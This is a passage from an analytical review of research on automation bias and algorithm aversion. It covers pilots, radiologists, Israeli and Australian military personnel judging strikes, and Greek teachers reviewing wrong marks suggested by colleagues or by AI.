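Accountability could have a similar effect. Officials may have to justify a forecast to a superior or an inquiry, and they can explain their own judgment more easily than a number that came without reasons. The advice in the experiment came without reasons whether it was attributed to people or to an algorithm, which fits the professionals' indifference to the source. However, they did not expect to have to justify their survey answers, so this explanation assumes that they carried over a habit from work. At work, accountability could also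 increase deference, since following an approved system may be easier to defend than overruling it.

Professional identity is harder to test as an explanation. Logg and colleagues recount that clinical experts in the 1950s were sceptical when the psychologist Paul Meehl reported that simple formulas predicted better than they did. People who are paid for their judgment have something to lose by admitting that a formula does as well. But people with no professional reputation at stake also favour their own answers over other people's. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88% of participants chose to be paid according to an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Attorneys in an earlier study gave less weight than law students to a second opinion on a verdict, so professionals may resist any advice that competes with their judgment.

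An experiment could separate some of these explanations by asking professionals how accurate they think they and the advisor are. The formula converts those two estimates into a weight for the advice. If people give the advice roughly that weight, their beliefs explain the discounting, and the researcher can check whether those beliefs are true. If they give it much less, accountability or identity becomes a more plausible explanation.

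*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. Researchers could use this training to test more directly whether overconfidence leads officials to discount an algorithm's forecasts. They could train a randomly chosen half of a group of officials, then offer the forecasts to the whole group. The trained half should give the forecasts more weight if overconfidence is the cause, but the training should make little difference if the cause is distrust of the algorithm.

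## Experienced pilots and radiologists given wrong advice

Experiments with airline pilots and radiologists show that experts sometimes follow bad machine advice as well as ignore good advice. The security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, but pilots and radiologists use machines that are usually right, and many accepted wrong advice that they could have caught by checking other evidence in front of them.

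### The false engine fire

*Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on professional pilots flying a simulated glass cockpit, where screens replace most of the dials. The researchers planted failures in the automation. The system did not announce some problems, so pilots could miss them, and it also gave a false alert of an engine fire. Pilots generally shut the engine down in response, even though the other instruments showed no sign of a fire. Pilots with more flight hours were no better at catching the failures.

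When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues that would have confirmed the fire but had never appeared. This makes such errors hard to investigate by interview, because a pilot who obeyed the alert without checking may sincerely report having checked.

The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but this correlation does not show that feeling accountable reduced errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more instruments.

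*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They tracked a target, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half had no automation. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

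Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The gauges were always right, so the students had no good reason to believe the aid over them. The aid still helped overall, raising correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

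These students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events and gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. People can therefore underrate a machine and still follow its mistakes, because a low opinion of it helps only if it leads them to check its advice.

Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors. Skitka interprets the correlations as showing the opposite, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations are negative and compare students' errors with their estimates of how often the aid failed. The correlations may only reflect that students who checked the gauges noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

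### Adding a second person

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch some of what the first one missed. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor the display and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Overall, crews missed an average of 1.85 events out of six, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. The experiment was large enough to detect a drop from 1.85 to 0.6 missed events, but a drop of half an event could have gone undetected. The second person also made no significant difference to how many wrong instructions crews followed, which averaged 3.25 out of six.

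One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the work. Another is that the multiplication problems kept the second student from watching the display. Either would make two people much less effective than two independent checks, but the experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

A parallel simulator study from 2001 found that automation bias persisted among professional crews with two pilots in the cockpit. Skitka notes that the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison. It therefore shows that a second pilot does not eliminate these errors, but not whether a second pilot prevents some of them.

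Some of Skitka's students also learned about omission and commission errors before they began. On average, they followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with the ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction or adding the word "Verify" to each message did not significantly help. The lesson about errors did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because people have no sign that anything needs checking when the machine gives no instruction. Similar training did not help the professional crews.

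### Why flying skill may not help with a screen

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, suggests why experience protected pilots so little. Pilots traditionally judged height, distance and weather from imperfect cues outside the aircraft. With practice they could do this intuitively, recognising when a descent "looks right". Mosier calls the accuracy of such judgments correspondence, because they have to match the physical world.

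A modern cockpit replaces many of those cues with precise numbers that are nearly always accurate. The pilot's main task is then to check that the numbers, the settings and the aircraft's current mode fit together, which Mosier calls coherence. This takes step-by-step analysis, and a simple display can hide a complicated system. Intuition built up by looking out of the window is little help in noticing that two settings are inconsistent.

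Mosier illustrates this with the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which the display would show as "–33". But they seem to have been in a different mode, in which "–33" means a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft came down at almost exactly that rate and hit a mountain. The number on the display was accurate, so the pilots could have found the mistake only by also checking the mode.

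The argument explains how an experienced pilot could be excellent at flying and poor at catching automation failures. But it remains a theory, because we can't tell from a crash what a differently trained crew would have done. To test it directly, researchers could train some experienced pilots to check displays for consistency, give others as much ordinary flying practice, and compare how many planted failures each group caught.

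### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Radiologists look directly at the evidence when they read an image, so their expertise should transfer better. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists at three levels of experience, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of images that each group rated correctly.

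| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might miss the effect of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the images wrong.

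Of the 40 suggestions after the first 10 mammograms, 28 were right and 12 were wrong. For these, the rates in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced radiologists barely beat that because they rejected some right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

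The falls compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they combine the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice, as in the trial of AI-trained physicians. The groups were also small, averaging nine radiologists each. Years of experience were not assigned at random, so very experienced radiologists may also differ from their juniors in confidence or in attitudes to new software. The test was unusually severe because the system was wrong 30% of the time after a perfect start.

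### Does experience predict who benefits?

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample and reached an apparently different conclusion. The researchers analysed data from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without predictions from a real AI system. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The researchers measured how far each probability was from the correct one, and how much this error shrank with AI.

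AI helped some radiologists and harmed others. Average error fell by 0.47 points among the half who benefited most and rose by 0.36 among the other half. The researchers then used three traits to try to predict who would benefit: more than six years' experience, specialising in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the rest by 0.09. No single trait was a reliable predictor either.

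These estimates each have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the model could have missed a moderate difference. Splitting radiologists at six years of experience is also crude, because it groups someone with seven years with someone who has thirty.

The finding does not contradict the mammography experiment, because the average effect of AI combines gains from right advice with losses from wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time. A junior gains 4 points of accuracy when the advice is right and loses 36 when it is wrong, while a veteran gains 2 and loses 18. The average effect is zero for both (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 36 for the junior and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18 for the veteran), even though wrong advice does the junior twice as much harm. Experience can therefore protect people from wrong advice without predicting who benefits from AI overall.

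The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered far more than the radiologist's background. When the AI was within 20 points of the correct probability, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points. AI errors that large barely affected the averages because they occurred in only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in the most accurate range.

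The AI's mistakes did more harm when they overstated the chance of disease. Radiologists' error rose by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but fell by 2.5 to 2.7 points when it was up to 40 points too low. Yu and colleagues caution against inferring a psychological mechanism from such patterns, because the AI's prediction is related to how likely disease was in the first place. For example, if radiologists tend to overstate that chance, an AI that understates it could correct them by accident.

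### Do weaker radiologists gain more?

Skill is a more direct measure of expertise than years of experience. Yu and colleagues show that a study can easily find that weaker radiologists gain more from AI even when they do not, because of regression to the mean, as in the Dunning-Kruger studies. Radiologists who were only unlucky without AI look weak, and their later recovery looks like a benefit of AI.

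When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add about 0.3 points of benefit. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it. Using the same cases for both measurements could also explain some of the result for the medical students described earlier, where those who had done worst without AI improved most.

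Grouping people by seniority avoids this problem, because seniority does not depend on luck with a few images, but the results are still mixed. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), which concerns collapsed lungs, cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers gained most. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, which compared 111 radiologists, average scores rose by 20 points for juniors, 25 for the intermediate group and 17 for seniors, from starting scores of just under 600. All the radiologists read 50 images without AI and then 50 different ones with it, so practice or easier images could have caused some of the gains.

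In the pneumothorax study, specialists in emergency medicine also benefited greatly, and their performance on subtle cases improved by 42.6 points with AI. These physicians are experts in treating emergencies, but reading X-rays is only one part of their job. A job title such as "specialist" can therefore be a poor guide to expertise in the specific task the AI performs.

### Newer tests of wrong advice

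In newer experiments with wrong advice, inexperienced readers were again the most vulnerable, but the results differ from those of the mammography experiment on how well experience protects readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, on brain scans. Each read 20 cases with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false.

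| Readings that rated a case with a false AI finding as unremarkable | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| **Moderately experienced** | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| **Very experienced** | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The AI's false findings had no visible effect on how often the very experienced readers called a case unremarkable. This may be partly because some false alarms marked harmless variations in anatomy, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. A specialist who has seen many of these can recognise one immediately. But these readers supplied only 30 readings, and the total can stay the same when individual readings change in opposite directions.

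Resistance to wrong advice may not take decades to acquire. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty, on simulated breast imaging cases. For residents early in their training, wrong AI estimates nearly halved diagnostic accuracy in cases of cancer. Advanced residents who had completed a period of training in breast imaging were about as accurate with wrong estimates as with right ones. They did slightly better with wrong estimates in two comparisons, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

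Early-stage residents had trouble classifying images even when the AI was right. In cases of cancer, they chose the correct BI-RADS category only 44% of the time but the correct next step for the patient 92% of the time. Apparently they could act on the AI's high risk estimate without being able to classify the image themselves. Anyone who depends on the AI that much has little basis for rejecting its advice when it is wrong.

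Surprisingly, these trainees resisted the wrong advice, while the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment lost 37 points. Recent practice in the exact task may protect people better than years in the profession. The cancers in the trainees' experiment may also have been easier to see. Or a risk estimate may be easier to disregard than a suggested category, since the mammography suggestions supplied the answer the radiologists had to give. The two experiments differed in all of these respects and others, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

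### How an expert can make both mistakes

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The same radiologist can show both without any change of attitude.

Experts can give all advice the same low weight. In their earlier study of radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues estimated that the radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26, when the ideal was 1, and their own information a weight of 0.87. Under that model, a radiologist whose own reading implies a 10% chance of disease will report about 24% if the AI's estimate is 95%, compared with 13% without the AI.

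If the patient has the disease, the AI was right and the radiologist gave it too little weight, because giving both sources full weight would have produced an estimate of 68%. If the patient is healthy, the AI was wrong and moved the radiologist's estimate 11 points in the wrong direction. As with the tutors, giving the advice little weight reduces both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of right advice.

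That account fits small changes in a probability better than it fits the mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions often changed the final category. Alternatively, experts may trust themselves on some cases and the machine on others. A radiologist with a definite opinion may reject the AI's advice even when the advice is right, then accept whatever it suggests on a hard image. If the AI also tends to get hard images wrong, the radiologist will defer to it when its advice is likely to be wrong.

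*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Deferring more on hard cases is reasonable only if the machine handles them better than the person does.

### Reliability, time pressure and the timing of advice

High past reliability may lead experts to stop checking, but the mammography experiment did not isolate its effect. The students in Skitka's study underrated the aid's reliability and still followed it, which suggests that deference does not require a belief that the machine is reliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.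 Warnings may reduce deference less than experience of actual failures does, because a general warning doesn't identify which cases need checking.

The evidence on time pressure is more indirect. Radiologists in *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* spent about 66 seconds on each image without AI and 39 seconds with it. Less time leaves less opportunity to notice a mistake, but the two sets of images were different and the readers had already practised on 50 others. An aid also may not free up attention for checking. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid found the work as difficult as those without it and were no better at tracking the target. To isolate time pressure, researchers would have to vary the time limit at random and give experts both right and wrong advice under each limit.

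The timing of AI advice could strongly affect how a radiologist reads an image. If the AI's mark is on the screen from the start, the radiologist may examine the marked area closely and neglect the rest. A radiologist who reads the image first can compare their own opinion with the AI's, but may anchor on that first opinion.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten residents read mammograms unaided, then reassessed them with the AI's output. The study shows which answers changed after the advice, but it cannot show whether reading unaided first reduced deference, because every resident worked in the same order. The five more experienced residents had only 6 to 12 months of breast imaging experience, so comparing them with the other five provides little evidence about experts.

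A better test would randomly assign experienced radiologists to see the AI's output either immediately or after committing to an answer, with the same images and planted errors for both groups. If committing first only makes radiologists stubborn, they should reject more of both the right and the wrong advice. If it helps them judge the advice, they should reject more of the wrong advice but accept about as much of the right advice as the other group.

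## Israeli and Australian personnel deciding whether to fire

The pilots and radiologists who followed wrong advice had other evidence to consult, but an officer deciding whether to approve an air strike may have only a summary of the intelligence on the target and no independent way to check it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants considered simulated strikes, with intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts.

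The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that personnel might be expected either to defer to the machine because it seems objective and efficient, or to prefer human analysts because they know that AI has limits and are unsure who would answer for its mistakes.

Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that Israeli and Australian personnel were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than from AI, especially when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky gives the direction of the differences but not their size, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

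### What a preference for human analysts shows

This result does not establish algorithm aversion as defined earlier, although the researchers call it algorithmic aversion. Without known right answers, nobody can say whether the strikes participants refused were justified.

Suppose officers consider 100 recommended strikes, of which only 50 are justified. They approve 90 if human analysts recommend them and 80 if a machine does. These officers are averse to the machine compared with the analysts, yet at least 30 of the 80 strikes they approve on its advice are unjustified, which is a severe automation bias given the machine's accuracy. If all 100 strikes were justified, the same officers would be too reluctant to follow the machine.

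The finding of no automation bias therefore means that participants did not defer to the machine more than to people, though they may have deferred too much to both. The gap could also come from too much trust in fellow officers rather than distrust of AI. A third group that received the same intelligence with no source named would help separate these explanations.

People may distrust machines more as the stakes rise, which would explain the larger gap at high levels of civilian harm, but a constant level of distrust could also explain it. The laws of war forbid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and that advantage depends on how likely the target is to be genuine. An officer should therefore demand more certainty when more civilians are at risk. For example, an officer might believe that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the machine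 80% of the time. Both sources are good enough if few civilians are at risk and the officer requires 60% certainty, but only the human analysts are if many are at risk and the officer requires 85%, even though the officer's opinion of the machine is the same.

Fear of blame is another possible explanation. Officers might find a disastrous strike harder to defend if they had relied on a machine, and this would matter most when many civilians could die. Asking participants how likely each target was to be genuine would help test this. If they gave the machine's targets the same probability as the analysts' but still approved fewer of them, fear of blame would be a more plausible explanation than doubts about accuracy.

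### Showing the source information

The gap between the two sources disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the extra information was three pieces of source data for each strike, added in the second experiment. If so, the evidence that the extra detail closed the gap comes partly from comparing two experiments, whose participants may have differed in other ways.

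According to the abstract, the explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the machine's recommendations. People who can examine the evidence have less reason to care who compiled it. But explanations can also persuade people without improving their judgment. The physicians who found support in a chatbot's citations accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong. A direct test would include some targets with weak or contradictory source data. Participants who evaluated the evidence thoughtfully should approve fewer of those strikes, while participants who were only reassured by the detail would approve more strikes regardless of the quality of the data.

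The same reader's comment reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, and that technological literacy was related to how certain people felt about their decisions. None of this shows that these traits change how people respond to AI. Men may have the same preference for human analysts as women, even if they approve more strikes from both sources. The certainty related to technological literacy could be about approving a strike or about refusing it. Shereshevsky's summary has no results by rank or combat experience.

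### The Australian shoot-or-hold experiment

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from all services at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Most were in their third year. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They saw the scene for themselves in 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each, aiming with a mouse and clicking to shoot. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, and the trainees' orders were to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

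In one series of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothing. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, either right or wrong, and others had none. The correct response was to shoot if the stranger was a genuine threat, such as one aiming a rifle at the gunner's colleagues, and to hold fire otherwise.

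Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees relied on what they saw, and describe the correct decisions as fairly obvious. Their coefficients cast doubt on how obvious the decisions were. If they fitted a standard logit model, adding the coefficients gives the log-odds of a correct decision. For a stranger with a camera in the higher-resolution clips, the sum is 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, which is a probability of 29%. The same calculation gives the other rates.

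| Estimated share of correct decisions | Higher resolution | Lower resolution |
|---|---|---|
| **First series, rifle** | 93% | 82% |
| **First series, camera** | 29% | 14% |
| **Second series, gun** | 96% | 98% |
| **Second series, phone** | 94% | 87% |

On these figures, trainees shot most of the people carrying cameras, so a correct label could prevent many mistakes in those clips. It could prevent very few in the second series, where trainees were nearly always right anyway.

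### Could the experiment have detected a modest effect?

The model for the higher-resolution clips in the first series gives the most precise estimate of the labels' effect. Its coefficients are 0.00 for right labels and 0.14 for no labels. The three effects add up to zero in this kind of coding, so the coefficient for wrong labels is −0.14, which is 0.14 lower than for right labels. If the three conditions were about equally common, the standard error of that difference is about √3 × 0.21, or 0.36, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.85. At the top of that range, right labels would more than double the odds of a correct decision compared with wrong ones.

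If trainees watching the camera clips held fire 27% of the time with wrong labels and 40% of the time with right ones, the improvement would be important in practice, but this model would fail to detect it about six times in ten. The rate would have to rise from 27% to about 50% for the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Combining both series and both resolutions gives a more precise estimate, but right labels could still have raised the odds of a correct decision by about 80% or lowered them by a third.

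Dobos and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the labels had "no real impact". Their results are evidence against effects as large as those in the mammography experiment, but they don't rule out the moderate effects that many other experiments have found.

### Why trainees might ignore the labels

Ignoring the labels was a sensible strategy in this experiment. As in the West Point cadets' aircraft task, people lost nothing by disregarding the machine. Right and wrong labels were equally common across the full set of clips, so someone who believed every label would have gained nothing on average. The researchers had also warned trainees that labels could be wrong.

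The labels also didn't indicate whether to fire. Software can label an object as a rifle, but the orders required hostile intent, and civilians in the area carried rifles too. Strictly speaking, trainees had no machine recommendation to defer to. A label of "shoot" or "hold fire" might have had more influence.

Dobos and colleagues add that people may prefer what they see to information from an unfamiliar technology, even if they accept that it is accurate. This fits the second series well, since the trainees judged well by eye there. In the camera clips, trusting their own eyes would have been a mistake. Perhaps the stranger's movements looked threatening, and trainees fired before they had read the label. Researchers could check this by looking at when the trainees clicked.

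The radiologists' mistakes show that a machine can influence people even when they can see the evidence. But the radiologists who read mammograms had first received a run of correct suggestions, while the trainees had no run of reliable labels to get used to.

The two military experiments are consistent with the idea that the source of advice matters less when people can examine the evidence. The Israeli participants preferred human analysts until they saw more of the underlying information, and the Australians, who saw the scene directly, showed no clear response to the labels. The tasks differed in too many ways for this comparison to test that idea.

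### Reports of very brief checks in Gaza

Press reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe what looks like strong deference to machine advice. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One source, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point it reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

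The army approved extensive use of the system after random sampling suggested that it was 90% accurate, according to sources in a Ynet report. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked, and checking a target's sex would catch only the women among them.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this account, saying in a response quoted by The Conversation that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets. The argument resumed in September 2026 with the release of *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. The film draws on testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Ben Kimon reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) that the military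 replied that AI has never independently selected targets, that Lavender is a database that assists analysts, and that operational commanders decide whether to strike.

A military official gave more detail in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). Analysts gather intelligence, and a separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate the target. Other staff plan the strike, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves, restricts or rejects it. Staff then check for new information before the strike, and a separate unit reviews the results afterwards. The official, who had not seen the full film, said that its interviewees had worked only in the first of these seven stages and could not have seen what happened later.

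Both accounts could be partly true. The IDF's reply relies heavily on its binding directives, while the sources describe what they did in practice. A directive can require an independent check without ensuring that anyone has time to do it properly. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on a target may not know how long a later officer spent. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the crucial question is whether targets went through a second round of analysis and vetting before they reached the team that handled the strike.

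Abraham was behind both the film and the 2024 report, so the film is not fully independent confirmation of the report. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems. Records of the time spent on each target and the share of targets rejected at each stage would settle much of the dispute.

### Workload, orders and real consequences

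By Abraham's account, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. An officer who followed that policy was deferring to commanders who had decided to trust the machine. The same officer might have preferred human analysts in an experiment that offered a free choice. The reports of 20-second checks, even if accurate, therefore don't prove that officers believed the machine too readily.

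Workload could have a similar effect. One person checking 37,000 names would need about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at 10 minutes each. The longer checks would take 20 people working eight hours a day nearly 39 days. The army could therefore check names more carefully only if it assigned enough people and allowed them enough time.

There is some evidence that Israeli personnel were under pressure to work quickly. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an essay strongly critical of the campaign, recounts a report that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours instead of 5,000. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by the 35th day, an average of about 430 a day. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynet also described constant pressure to supply more targets.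 The IDF has acknowledged that haste can cause errors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, but its example was a chaotic hostage rescue, not the routine review of targets.

When a target passes through several stages of review, each reviewer may also rely on the others. The students in Skitka's study missed about as many events in pairs as alone. Similarly, an analyst who expects a verification officer, a lawyer and a commander to examine a target may check it less carefully. The number of stages is therefore a poor guide to how many independent checks a target receives.

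Real consequences could make officers more or less cautious than participants in a simulation. Knowing that people will die might make them more careful, but in a war, a genuine target they decline to strike could later kill someone on their own side. Anger and exhaustion may also affect their decisions. Participants in an experiment know that researchers are studying their decisions, and some of the Israeli personnel may have wanted to appear careful after the public criticism of Lavender.

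Researchers could use the replica system to test the effects of workload and orders. They could randomly vary the number of targets per hour and whether a commander had already approved the system for general use, and include some clearly mistaken targets. If officers under a heavy workload stopped preferring human analysts and approved more of the mistaken targets, the earlier experiment and the press reports would no longer seem to conflict.

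Operational records alone would be a poor way to study how rank affects deference to AI. The official who spoke to i24NEWS said that strikes with higher expected civilian casualties needed approval from higher levels of command. Senior commanders would therefore tend to review strikes that put more civilians at risk. If they rejected more AI-generated targets than their juniors did, the reason could be the expected harm rather than their seniority.

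An AI system can also increase the number of strikes even when officers are averse to its recommendations. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Officers who approved 90% of the targets from the human-led process would authorise 90 strikes a year, while officers wary enough of the machine to approve only half of its targets would authorise more than 9,000. Shereshevsky presents the danger of this expansion as a theoretical argument, and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems.

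## Teachers, police officers and support staff who can overrule a system

The Israeli personnel preferred human analysts to a machine, but Greek teachers preferred the machine when they reviewed marks that were too low. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers a piece of student work from their own subject area, a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the mark at random to a colleague or to an AI.

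The suggested mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured the "fairness gap", the number of points between that mark and the fair one.

| | Colleague's mark | AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
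| **Too harsh (5 instead of 8)** | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| **Too lenient (5 instead of 2)** | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers thought an AI had given the mark. This estimate is adjusted for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics, and its confidence interval runs from about 8% to 36%. The raw averages differ by only 14%.

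A teacher who left a harsh 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points, so the AI label widened the average gap by as much as if one more teacher in ten had left the mark alone. Teachers were nearly 1.4 points out even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, although the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Most of the gap therefore had nothing to do with AI. Nobody marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the suggested 5 from that of teachers' own marking standards.

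The result for lenient marks is less certain. Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the two labels, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. They also report a significantly larger AI effect for harsh marks in a model combining both scenarios. But the separate estimates differ by 0.41 points, and if they are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.28, so it would not be significant. The evidence that teachers defer to a harsh AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they treat a lenient one differently.

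### Which teachers deferred to the harsh AI mark

The AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological literacy highly (0.49). It had little or no detectable effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. The effect did not vary significantly with teaching experience, which averaged about 20 years.

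Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark, but these estimates don't show that. They compare each group's response to an AI with its response to a colleague. For example, younger teachers could be off by 1.2 points after seeing a colleague's mark and 1.7 after an AI's, while older teachers are off by 1.7 after either. The AI label would then affect only the younger teachers, but they would still mark at least as fairly as the older ones. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution because the confidence intervals for some groups overlap.

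The teachers rated their own technological literacy, which is not the same as familiarity with AI. The median rating was 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so the split mostly separated very confident teachers from slightly less confident ones. The researchers asked about AI use only after the marking. Nearly half the teachers used generative AI at least weekly to prepare lessons and about a quarter had never tried it, but the published results do not compare teachers by use. Such a comparison would be more informative about AI background, and one based on a test of AI knowledge would be better still.

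The teachers deferred to the AI even though they generally rated it as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, Megalokonomou says in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem more competent. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%, which add up to more than 100% because the two perceptions overlap.

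A more serious problem with the explanation is that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI, as the researchers report elsewhere in the paper. Teachers did so even when the mark was harsh, though by a smaller margin. If teachers defer more to markers they consider able, they would have to consider the AI more able than a colleague for its label to increase deference through perceived ability. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so some may have justified the mark they had just accepted.

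Every suggested mark was wrong, so the experiment measured commission errors but not algorithm aversion. A teacher who readily accepted a wrong mark from the AI might also have been more willing to accept a correct one.

### Where the 95% figure for Spanish police comes from

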